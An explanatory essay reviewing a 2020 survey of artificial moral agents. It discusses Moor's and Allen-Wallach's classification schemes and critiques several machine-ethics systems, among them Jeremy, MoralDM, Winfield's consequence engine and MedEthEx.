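# "Artificial Moral Agents: A Survey of the Current Status" (Cervantes and colleagues, 2020)

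## What the survey is and how it classifies moral agents

"Artificial Moral Agents: A Survey of the Current Status" is a review article on machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines procedures for behaving ethically. José-Antonio Cervantes, Sonia López, Luis-Felipe Rodríguez and three co-authors wrote it, and *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it online in November 2019 and in print in 2020 (volume 26, pages 501–532). They review computational models of moral decision-making from the previous two decades and propose a taxonomy for them. They describe eleven systems and conclude that none could yet replace human judgment in hard cases.

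Cervantes and colleagues do not explain how they chose the eleven systems. The article lists no databases, search terms or rules for including or excluding a system, all of which a systematic review would state. Readers therefore cannot repeat the search or tell whether the eleven make up most of the field or a small part of it. This makes the survey a poor source for how common each kind of design is. A design that appears more often in the survey may be more common in the field, or the authors may simply have read more about it.

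The idea of ethical machines is older than the research. In the 1940s, Isaac Asimov wrote three laws requiring his fictional robots to avoid harming humans, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. He then wrote many stories about how these laws conflict, as Wallach (2007) recounts in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, use an everyday example to make the case for engineering ethical machines. After Colin Allen drove from Texas to California, a petrol pump refused his credit card. The card company's computer had detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no spending in between, and flagged the account. The stakes were low, but the three ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. They also explain that careful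 engineers are not enough, because hundreds of people contribute to a complex machine, often in separate companies, and none of them can fully predict how it will respond to a new situation. The machine itself therefore needs some way of assessing its options.

Cervantes and colleagues define an artificial moral agent, or AMA, as a piece of software or a robot that can behave morally, or can at least keep from behaving immorally. The second half of that definition is easy to meet, since even a toaster that never catches fire avoids doing harm. Wallach traces the phrase "artificial moral agents" to a 2000 paper by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, and uses it more narrowly, for systems that are sensitive to moral considerations as they carry out their tasks.

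Two families of ethical theory come up throughout the survey. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one whose consequences bring the greatest net good to everyone affected. A utilitarian machine would have to predict outcomes and add up their benefits and harms. Deontologists judge an action by something other than its consequences, usually by duties such as keeping promises or not killing. A deontological machine would check an action against its duties even when breaking one would lead to a better result.

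### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

The taxonomy combines two older schemes whose creators had different purposes. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, created one of them to clear up confusion about what machine ethics is. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, Moor (2006) observes that one person could call machine ethics an obvious fact, because humans are machines and humans have ethics. Another could call it obviously impossible, because ethics is emotional expression and machines have no emotions. These two people are discussing different things. Distinguishing several kinds of ethical machine lets people at least argue about the same kind.

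Moor distinguishes four kinds of moral agent, and Cervantes and colleagues keep three. They drop the weakest, the ethical impact agent, which is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives the example of a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Another example is the robot camel jockey, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride camels in Qatar.

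Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, typically concerning safety or security. The survey's examples are cash machines and autopilots. Moor includes cash machines because they must pay out the right amount, check that funds are available, and often limit how much a customer can withdraw in a day. The machine has no representation of honesty or theft, but its designers considered both and built in fixed responses.

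Explicit ethical agents process ethical information themselves. They can work out what to do in a variety of situations and resolve conflicts between principles in a way that fits the facts. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (their thoughts are about things) and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor argues that researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents are too ambitious a target for now and implicit agents are too modest. Moor responds to the objection that ethics requires consciousness by pointing to chess computers, which aren't conscious but play well because they get adequate information about the game and process it properly. A robot might handle ethical decisions in the same way. If so, the quality of their decisions doesn't distinguish explicit agents from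 full ones.

Moor adds that a single agent can belong to more than one class, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

The other scheme comes from Colin Allen, a philosopher; Iva Smit, a consultant on AI-based decision systems; and Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), they ask how to build agents that act as if they were moral agents. They compare strategies for doing this and argue that different strategies call for different criteria of success. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, the same three deliberately postpone the question of whether such an agent would be genuinely moral, partly because they disagree about whether a computer could have a mind.

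In a top-down design, the designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and the agent applies it. Wallach describes a comprehensive theory, which could be utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's laws, as defining how the whole system evaluates a course of action. In an interview in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen recalls that the approach grew out of asking whether anyone can actually compute the theories of Kant or Bentham. One reason to doubt it is that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none at all. Allen and colleagues also point out that the consequences of an action are essentially limitless, so a machine that tried to count them all would never finish.

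In a bottom-up design, the agent gets no ethical theory and forms its moral judgment from cases or experience. Wallach describes designers creating an environment in which an agent explores courses of action, learns, and earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. In another version, researchers simulate evolution and watch whether cooperation emerges among artificial life forms. Wallach cautions that learning and evolution are slow even on fast computers, and that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have. Allen and colleagues say that imitating child development might be the most practicable route, but they note that this process does not reliably produce moral humans.

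A hybrid design combines rules given in advance with what the agent has learned. Allen thinks human beings work this way, and in the 2010 interview describes moral agency as a mixture of top-down and bottom-up processes that often run on different time scales. People ask what questions they can before they act and return to the rest afterwards, hoping to react better next time. In this view, duties, consequences and dispositions all count, and no higher principle ranks them.

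### The combined table

Cervantes and colleagues list Moor's classes in one column and the three designs in the next. They add a column of their own, the "criterion", for what an agent bases its moral decisions on. The table below shows their scheme, with the meanings paraphrased.

| Category | Strategy | Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit agent | – | Non-malicious code | The machine does its job reliably and contains no code meant to cause harm |
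| Explicit agent | Top-down | Normative ethics | The agent applies an ethical theory that its designers chose |
| Explicit agent | Top-down | Situationism | The agent has more than one ethical basis from its designers and decides by the situation which to use |
| Explicit agent | Bottom-up | Empirical basis | The agent has no theory and judges from cases or experience |
| Explicit agent | Hybrid | Situationism | The agent uses both given rules and learned judgment, according to the situation |
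| Full agent | Top-down | Normative ethics | As for an explicit agent |
| Full agent | Top-down | Situationism | As for an explicit agent |
| Full agent | Bottom-up | Empirical basis | As for an explicit agent |
| Full agent | Hybrid | Situationism | As for an explicit agent |

In the survey, "situationism" means that an agent uses more than one ethical basis to make decisions, depending on the situation. Psychologists use the word differently, for the thesis that circumstances explain people's behaviour better than character does.

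An invented program called Warden can illustrate the classification. It manages a public library's borrowing records and decides who may see them.

1. Ask whether Warden deals in ethical considerations at all. If it simply opens a record for anyone who types the right password, and does so reliably, it is an implicit agent with non-malicious code as its criterion. The sorting stops there.
2. Suppose instead that Warden weighs each request on ethical grounds, whether it comes from a parent, a researcher or the police. Now it is explicit or full. Warden has no consciousness, intentions or free will, so it is explicit.
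3. Ask where its ethics came from. If the librarians wrote in a duty of confidentiality, the design is top-down. If they gave Warden 500 of their own past decisions and no theory, it is bottom-up. If they did both, it is a hybrid.
4. Find the criterion. A top-down Warden that always applies its one duty falls under normative ethics. If it keeps to that duty on ordinary days but counts consequences when someone's life is in danger, it falls under situationism. The Warden that learned from past decisions has an empirical basis.

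### Faults in the table, and what it is good for

The table doesn't help with step 2, because its rows for explicit agents and full agents are identical. Someone who knew a system's strategy and criterion still couldn't tell which of the two classes it belonged to without going back to Moor and asking about consciousness and free will. The layout also makes the classes look close together. The roboticist Alan Winfield warns against reading Moor's scheme that way in *How ethical is your ethical robot*. Winfield considers the step from impact agents to implicit ones fairly small and the step to explicit agents much bigger, and sees a "huge gulf" between explicit agents and full ones.

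Some of the full-agent rows may not make sense. A top-down agent applies the theory its designers chose, but an agent with free will could presumably examine that theory and reject it, and then the designers' choice would no longer determine what it does. The only known full agents are people, and on Allen's account people are hybrids. The duplicated rows do little practical harm as long as nobody claims to have built a full agent, but they make the taxonomy look about twice as detailed as it is.

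A different problem with the criterion column is that it mixes where an agent's ethics came from ("empirical basis") with how many ethical bases the agent has ("situationism"). Because an agent can have several bases whether or not it learned any of them, situationism appears under both top-down and hybrid designs, so the word alone does not identify the design. Some agents also don't fit the table. Suppose Warden has a single duty, never to release a record without the borrower's consent, and learns from past cases only what counts as consent. It is a hybrid because it combines a given rule with learning. But the table's only criterion for hybrids is situationism, which doesn't describe an agent with just one ethical basis. Separate columns for the source of the ethics and the number of bases would fix this.

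The survey's implicit class, meanwhile, includes almost any machine. Moor requires that designers build ethical considerations into the machine, while the survey requires only that it be reliable and free of malicious code. A pocket calculator meets that standard, as would Moor's punctual watch, an impact agent in the original scheme. By dropping the impact class, Cervantes and colleagues have in effect moved its reliable, non-malicious members into the implicit class. The criterion does exclude some machines, such as a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam, which is Moor's example of an implicit *unethical* agent. But it cannot separate a machine whose designers thought hard about safety from one that could never have hurt anyone. The survey's definition of an AMA is similarly broad and, taken literally, makes most working appliances artificial moral agents.

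The table also assigns each agent to one row. A realistic Warden would have a password check with an ethical procedure behind it, so it would be implicit in one part and explicit in another. Moor allows for such mixed cases, but a user of the table has to choose one category or classify the parts separately.

Combining the schemes was still sensible, because Moor classifies agents without specifying how they are designed, and the three designs don't determine what kind of agent results. An explicit agent, for example, might get its ethical knowledge from a large hand-written program, from training a neural network or from a genetic algorithm, all of which Moor mentions. Moor also says that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them. That qualification matters for the table, because without it a bottom-up agent with no stated principles could hardly count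 as explicit. Wallach does distinguish "operational morality", where designers can foresee every option and program the responses, from "functional morality", where the system has to assess moral challenges for itself. But this distinction is separate from the choice between top-down and bottom-up design.

Moor's scheme remains in use on its own, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. But "explicit" is too coarse a label for comparing actual systems, since it covers both a program that applies Kant's ethics and a program that has learned from a few hundred cases. The four explicit-agent rows separate these designs, which tend to go wrong in different places. Evaluating a top-down agent means checking what it does when its rules conflict or when it lacks the facts to apply them, while evaluating a bottom-up agent means checking which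 cases it learned from and who decided that the answers to those cases were right.

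## Agents given an ethical theory in advance

Cervantes and colleagues class five of their eleven systems as top-down. The program Jeremy compares actions by adding up pleasure, while the program W.D. weighs duties. MoralDM models how people answer moral dilemmas. The consequence engine simulates a robot's possible next moves so that the robot can keep others out of danger, and the fifth system lets a robot refuse orders. Much of the survey's account matches the original papers, but it contains some errors, and MoralDM would arguably fit better among the hybrids.

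### Jeremy

Jeremy applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, a form of utilitarianism that measures good and bad consequences as pleasure and displeasure. Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's creators, described it as "moral arithmetic", and Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, took Bentham at his word. Cervantes and colleagues give the program's formula as:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone the action affects

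The simpler 2006 version leaves out duration. The user describes an action, names a person it affects, and picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2). The user also picks a likelihood: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). After the user does this for every person and every action, Jeremy multiplies each pleasure value by its likelihood, adds the results for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

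Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and Ana is choosing between a party at home and dinner out. It is somewhat likely that Ana would find the party very pleasurable (2 × 0.5 = 1), and very likely that Ben would find it somewhat displeasurable (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), so the party totals 0.2. Dinner would very likely be somewhat pleasurable for Ana (1 × 0.8 = 0.8) and make no difference to Ben (0), so it totals 0.8 and Jeremy recommends it. If Ana had rated her enjoyment of the party "very likely", the party would also have scored 0.8 (1.6 − 0.8), and Jeremy would have shown a tie. The advice can therefore change when the user moves a single likelihood estimate one step on the three-step scale, and all the likelihoods are the user's own estimates.

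The 2006 article describes Jeremy as using only the arithmetic above, but Cervantes and colleagues write that it uses machine learning. They may have confused it with MedEthEx, a medical adviser by the same team, which does learn in that article. The error matters for the taxonomy because learning would make Jeremy a hybrid.

Anderson and colleagues evaluate the theory more than the program. They want an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical, and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Hedonistic act utilitarianism does well on the first three criteria, but most ethicists think it fails the fourth. Anderson and colleagues write that one could construct a case in which it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

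Under Jeremy's scoring, killing one person to save five rates much higher than refusing. If death scores −2, survival scores 2, and each outcome is very likely (a weight of 0.8), killing the one totals 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 and refusing totals −6.4. The scale also adds a fault that Bentham's theory doesn't have. Nothing can score below −2, so a death counts for no more than any other "very displeasurable" experience, and two people who would very much enjoy someone's death (1.6 each) outweigh the victim (−1.6).

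In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) defend utilitarian machines against this objection. They propose a "satisficing" version of the theory, which looks for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best possible one. They argue that the Andersons beg the question by assuming that moral rules need exceptions which utilitarianism can't supply. They also argue that their theory reaches the same verdict as the Andersons' approach in the Andersons' test case, a robot that must decide when to override an elderly patient's wishes. Agreement on one case is limited evidence, though, since theories that differ deeply often agree about ordinary cases.

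### W.D.

The same team's next program is named after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that no single principle could settle every moral question. Ross proposed a list of prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and passes a road accident on the way has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help. The duty to help is stronger here, but the promise still matters, so the person owes the friend an apology.

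Anderson and colleagues describe four of the seven duties on the list as "Kantian in spirit": fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends for wrongs), gratitude (returning favours) and justice (treating people as they deserve). They trace beneficence (doing the most good) and nonmaleficence (doing the least harm) to utilitarianism. The last duty, self-improvement, captures what they think is right in ethical egoism, that people have a special duty to themselves.

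Cervantes and colleagues nevertheless label W.D. utilitarian in their table of systems. The label is wrong for most of the duties. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, describe some of Ross's duties as teleological, meaning concerned with results, and others as deontological. The label would also lead a reader to expect the wrong behaviour. A utilitarian program may kill one person to save five, whereas Ross separates harm from benefit and makes the duty not to harm stronger than the duty to benefit. Anderson and colleagues use this same case to explain that ranking.

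Ross's theory is harder to program than Bentham's because it has no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. Ross tells people to use their intuition, and Anderson and colleagues object that this would let them rationalise whatever they felt like doing. A program could instead give each duty a weight, multiply that weight by how far an action satisfies or violates the duty, and add up the results, but by 2006 the team had concluded that such linear weights cannot express all the ways duties relate to one another.

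For example, suppose an ethicist thinks people may break a trivial promise to do someone a small favour, but may not break a solemn promise even to do someone a great favour. If the small stakes score 1 and the large ones score 2, beneficence must weigh more than fidelity for the small favour to outweigh the trivial promise. But for the solemn promise to outweigh the great favour, twice the weight of fidelity must exceed twice the weight of beneficence, so fidelity must weigh more. No pair of weights fits both judgments, although many sensible people would make both.

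Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, find a different problem with scoring duties. They imagine a company that sends a manager to prison on false testimony to satisfy the media and raise its share price. If ten thousand people each gain one unit of benefit, violating the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to stop the plan. If only one shareholder gains, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of one person's autonomy should depend on how many others profit. They direct this objection at the Andersons' later systems, but those learn logical rules and don't add up scores, so the objection is stronger against a weighted sum of duties than against those systems.

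Ross supplies no weights for his duties, so the classification of a program that uses them depends on where its weights come from. The program is top-down if its designers write them in, and a hybrid if it learns them from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases.

### MoralDM

MoralDM, from Northwestern University, starts from what people do, unlike Jeremy and W.D., which start from theories of what people ought to do. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, wanted MoralDM to reproduce a pattern that psychologists had found, in which people often decline to take the action that would save the most lives.

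Their main example is a convoy of food trucks on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending the convoy to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original psychological study tended not to divert the convoy. A common explanation is that life is a "sacred value", one that people refuse to trade off against anything else. When such a value is at stake, people pay less attention to the numbers and prefer doing nothing to doing something that violates it.

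MoralDM handles the dilemma in four steps:

1. **Language.** Someone rewrites the story in simplified English, and a language system turns it, with some human help, into logical statements about who acts, who dies and who is saved.
2. **Utilities.** The program adds up the consequences of each choice. Diverting the convoy gets 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing gets −900.
3. **Sacred values.** Fixed rules check whether the case involves a sacred value. Causing a death does, so the program raises a parameter, *k*, that makes it less sensitive to the difference between the utilities.
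4. **Decision.** With a sacred value present and the utilities classed as close, the program picks the choice that doesn't violate the value. The convoy stays on its route.

Cervantes and colleagues describe two modes in MoralDM, one utilitarian and one that prefers inaction. Dehghani and colleagues do the same in their overview, but their decision rules contain three methods. If no sacred value is involved, MoralDM maximises utility. If one is involved and the outcomes have similar utilities, it avoids violating that value. If the utilities instead differ by an order of magnitude, it goes back to maximising utility. The two-mode summary therefore omits an important feature of the model: enough lives can override a sacred value.

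The arithmetic in the third step doesn't work as printed. Dehghani and colleagues define two utilities A and B as close when |A − B| ≤ *k* × max(|A|, |B|), where *k* lies between 0 and 1. The difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, and the larger magnitude is 900, so *k* would have to be at least 2. But they report that the program classed the two as close with *k* = 1. Perhaps the code differs from the published formula. A version of MoralDM rebuilt from the formula would divert the convoy.

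Alongside these rules, MoralDM has a module that reasons by analogy. It compares the new case with every case the program has already solved, looking for a shared structure of causes and choices. The convoy case resembles an earlier one about moving road-safety funds from an area where they save 50 lives a year to one where they would save 200. MoralDM had decided against moving the funds, so the analogy also supports leaving the convoy alone. If the rules and the analogy disagree, MoralDM follows the rules. If only one of them produces an answer, it uses that one.

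Dehghani and colleagues ran three tests:

- **Eight scenarios from two psychological studies.** MoralDM gave the same answer as the human participants in all eight. The analogy module failed on three, including the very first, when it had no stored cases to draw on, and the rules covered for it.
- **Twelve scenarios from one of those studies.** MoralDM matched people on 11. The rules alone managed 8, and analogy alone managed 11. The language system could not translate 8 of the stories, so the researchers encoded those by hand.
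- **Learning from stored cases.** The researchers gave the analogy module every possible library of one to seven solved cases and tested it on the rest. Larger libraries produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer. The share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, a change that was not statistically significant.

MoralDM's score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it looks, because Dehghani and colleagues chose scenarios in which people pick the option with the lower total utility. A one-line program that always picked that option would have scored the same. A stronger test would include cases where people maximise utility, to show whether MoralDM can tell the two kinds apart. The learning result has a similar weakness, because the module answered more often when given extra cases but was not wrong any less often.

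The analogy module also makes "top-down" a doubtful label. MoralDM combines rules from its designers with a growing store of past decisions, which the survey elsewhere calls a hybrid. The designers based the rules on findings about human behaviour, including a preference for inaction that many philosophers would call a bias, rather than on an ethical theory they thought correct. A perfect score would therefore make MoralDM a good model of people, but its value as a moral adviser would depend on how good people's answers are.

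Scale is another limit. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, point out that comparing a new case with every stored one becomes computationally intractable once the program has knowledge comparable to a human's. They tested an extension that retrieves cases more selectively.

### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) turns from written dilemmas to physical robots. It begins with a robot and a person both heading towards a hole. For each of its four possible moves, the robot simulates what would happen to itself and to the person, then scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

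| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person, who doesn't fall in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

A short rule then selects the move. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. In this example it moves ahead and to the right, although that means a minor collision. Winfield and colleagues compare this with Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. In a later article Winfield describes its ethics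 as consequentialist, and says that consequences are convenient for engineers because a simulation can estimate them.

The working version used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, with a second robot standing in for the person. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, which only the rescuing robot could detect. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds into the future, which it could do because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. The rescuer drove close enough to the other robot to set off its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

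Winfield and colleagues ran three trials. In two of them, the rescuer avoided the hole every time when it was alone and succeeded every time when it had one robot to protect. They don't give the number of runs in either trial, so the 100% success rates could come from five runs or fifty.

In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. According to Winfield's (2014) blog post, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, the rescuer saved one robot in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 (9%), and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in 58% of runs.

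In each of the 14 failures, the rescuer had time to save one robot. Instead it started towards one, switched to the other and was too late for both, which Winfield calls dithering. Its simulation restarted every half second with no memory of the previous choice, and the rule favoured neither robot. The successes depended on chance. No two runs began in exactly the same way, and sometimes the simulation detected danger to one robot slightly earlier, which broke the tie.

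Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing, but decided that ethicists, not engineers, should write it. This is reasonable if the rule is about whose life matters more. But the robot could have avoided the worst result without such a rule by picking at random and sticking with its pick, which favours nobody. A reader commenting on Winfield's post quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots facing an exact tie do just that.

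As written, the selection rule also covers only one person and doesn't specify how to combine the dangers to several. It ignores a robot's own safety whenever the robot's options differ at all in how they affect the person, so a robot would drive into the hole to spare someone a light bump. The demonstration also relied on an overhead tracking system to locate the robots, a map supplied by the programmers, and a simulation that assumed the robot in danger would continue in a straight line.

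### A robot that rejects orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier projects that had given physical robots moral principles, the consequence engine and the Andersons' robot. The survey includes a possible third, *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, in which Briggs and Scheutz (2015) gave a Nao, a small humanoid robot, a procedure for deciding whether to obey a spoken order. Whether this counts as a moral principle depends on whether one considers a safety rule moral.

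Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that an order must meet before the robot accepts it:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity.** Is the robot physically able to do it, now and in general?
3. **Priority and timing.** Can the robot do it right now, given its other goals?
4. **Social role.** Does the speaker's relationship to the robot oblige it to obey?
5. **Permissibility.** Would doing it violate any normative principle?

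The paper focuses on social role and permissibility. A supervisor can oblige the robot to take on ordinary goals, but only an administrator can assign certain others. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and has no permission to refuse. In the demonstration, only one principle grants this permission, and it lets any agent refuse an action that could harm someone, including the robot itself.

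In the demonstration, the Nao stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. It declines, explaining that there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and the robot says that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and gives the order again, and the robot walks forward.

The two refusals sound alike but have different causes. When given the first order, the robot found no reason to object and began the walking routine, which checked the sonar sensors and stopped. The robot only then added the missing support to its stored beliefs. When given the second order, the safety principle applied, so the robot rejected the goal before trying it. In Moor's terms, the sonar check is implicit and the reasoning about permissibility is explicit, as in the Warden example.

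The safety principle covers harm from actions but not from inaction. If someone ordered this robot to bump into a person to keep them from falling into a hole, the principle would permit it to refuse, and under the rule for adopting goals it would refuse. Winfield's robot would bump into the person without being ordered to. Both systems are top-down and meant to prevent harm, so a buyer or regulator can predict little about what either would do from the category alone.

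Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations a proof of concept. They had also shown the robot rejecting orders because of an obstacle or because the speaker lacked authority, but they had not yet tested it systematically. They planned to generate many orders and situations and have people rate the replies, and to have volunteers direct the Nao to knock down towers of soda cans. Lying to the robot would be a harder test. The robot made an exception to its safety rule when the speaker promised to catch it, and Briggs and Scheutz describe no check on whether the speaker was close enough to do so.

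## Agents that learn and agents that combine learning with rules

Cervantes and colleagues classify the other six systems as bottom-up or hybrid, so each should get at least part of its ethics from cases or experience. The team that built Jeremy and W.D. also built two of these systems, MedEthEx and GenEth, which learn from ethicists' judgments.

### MedEthEx

MedEthEx advises on only one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues took the program's three duties, nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They left the book's fourth duty, justice, for later.

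Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction. If the patient will probably die without the treatment, accepting the refusal scores −2 for nonmaleficence and trying again scores 2. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, because it goes against the patient's wishes without forcing anything on them. Accepting scores 2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, and 1 if not. A fully autonomous decision must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

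MedEthEx compares the two actions by calculating a duty differential for each duty, which is the duty's score under one action minus its score under the other. The team trained the program on four cases, shown here with the differentials in favour of the action the ethicists preferred.

| Case | Preferred action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient with long-standing religious beliefs refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
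| 2. A patient who has heard false rumours refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer, convinced that he is healthy, refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. A patient who seems depressed refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

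There are 18 possible cases in all, because the dilemma allows three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy.

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples marked true or false. The four cases above are the true examples. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs of its differentials and gives four false examples. The program searches for a set of clauses that covers every true example and no false one. Each clause sets a minimum for each differential. For case 1, a minimum of 3 for autonomy is enough to exclude every false example, because none has an autonomy differential above 2. The program leaves the other two minimums at −4, the lowest possible value, so they exclude nothing.

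In the rule that MedEthEx learned, one action supersedes another (is ethically preferable to it) if the differentials in its favour satisfy at least one of these clauses:

1. nonmaleficence ≥ −4, beneficence ≥ −4 and autonomy ≥ 3
2. nonmaleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
3. nonmaleficence ≥ 1, beneficence ≥ −4 and autonomy ≥ −2
4. nonmaleficence ≥ −4, beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

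Clause 1 covers the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous, and the worker should accept it. Of the nine in which it is not, six would involve some harm if the worker accepted the refusal, so under clause 3 the worker should try again. Clause 4 adds one case in which accepting would do no harm but the patient would miss a large benefit. Clause 2 covers the last two, where little is at stake and the worker should accept.

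Cervantes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a patient who refuses an antibiotic out of irrational fear. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores 4 higher than accepting the refusal on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and 2 lower on autonomy, which satisfies clause 3. If the refusal rests on settled religious belief, as in case 1, trying again scores 3 lower on autonomy, which no clause permits. Accepting the refusal scores 3 higher on autonomy and satisfies clause 1, even though the patient will probably die.

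A single point on the autonomy scale therefore determines whether the worker argues with a dying patient. MedEthEx's interface helps the user choose the score by asking questions based on ethicists' knowledge, but the user still has to judge whether the patient is frightened or devout. Many people would find that judgment harder than the step the program automates.

Fixed weights, which the team had already rejected, could not reproduce even the four training verdicts, because two of the cases require incompatible weights. Trying again scores higher in case 3 only if the weights of nonmaleficence and beneficence add up to more than the weight of autonomy, but accepting scores higher in case 1 only if they add up to less than three-quarters of autonomy's weight.

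Anderson and colleagues consider the rule philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. Under the rule, any harm justifies challenging a doubtful refusal, but a lost benefit does so only if it is large. This ranking was already present in the ethicists' verdicts, though. They said the worker should accept the refusal in case 2, where a small benefit was at stake, and try again in case 3, where there was also a small harm. The program added a precise statement of a pattern in those verdicts.

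The rule is less dependable outside the 18 cases, in all of which any harm or benefit at stake favours treatment. Suppose a patient has no preference between a drug that would prevent severe harm and an operation that would greatly improve their quality of life. The drug leads by 4 on nonmaleficence and satisfies clause 3. The operation leads by 4 on beneficence and satisfies clause 4. Each supersedes the other, so MedEthEx cannot recommend either. The learning method is prone to this kind of failure because it treats a clause as universal until someone supplies a counterexample. Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other dilemmas involving the same duties, and a case like this one would have forced them to revise it.

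### A trial of a different program

Researchers tested *MedEthEx Online*, a teaching program, with 173 medical students. The survey mistakenly reports this as a test of MedEthEx, which an unrelated team built. Fleetwood, Vaught and colleagues (2000) describe *MedEthEx Online* as a website where a student plays the doctor and types questions to an on-screen patient, who replies in text, audio and video. The student can consult experts, such as a lawyer or an ethicist, before choosing what to do. The program then comments on the choice and on the student's communication skills. It has no learned rule and does not work out which action is right.

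The trial took place in a required bioethics course at a medical school in Philadelphia. One group of 89 students had eight lectures and eight small-group discussions. The other 84 had the same lectures but used the program instead of a discussion for two topics, confidentiality and assisted suicide. Both groups averaged 83 on the final exam. In interviews with actors playing patients, the students who had used the program covered more of the ethical content (69% against 55%), but the actors were less satisfied with them (79% against 87%).

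These results are about how to teach ethics to students. They couldn't show whether the Andersons' adviser gives good advice, because the team first published on it in 2005. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) still called it a prototype. The shared name probably caused the mistake. The mistake is serious because, without the trial, the survey's only evidence for MedEthEx is a rule that fits its training cases and extends plausibly to 14 others. The 2006 article on computing ethics reports no test in which outside ethicists judged those 14 cases.

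### GenEth

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extend the method to dilemmas of any kind. GenEth starts with no duties, whereas MedEthEx started with three. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then describes a case, says which action is right and names the morally relevant features. The program infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. If the ethicist judges two cases differently but describes them identically, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist then has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

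One of the dilemmas is whether a car should take control from its driver. The ethicist's cases produced five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver is going far over the speed limit for no apparent reason. With the duties in that order, taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (0, 0, 1, −2, 0). The difference is (0, 0, −2, 4, 0), so taking control scores 2 lower on autonomy and 4 higher on the speed limit. The ethicist judged that the car should take over. Cervantes and colleagues print different scores for the two actions because they mixed in a lane change from another case.

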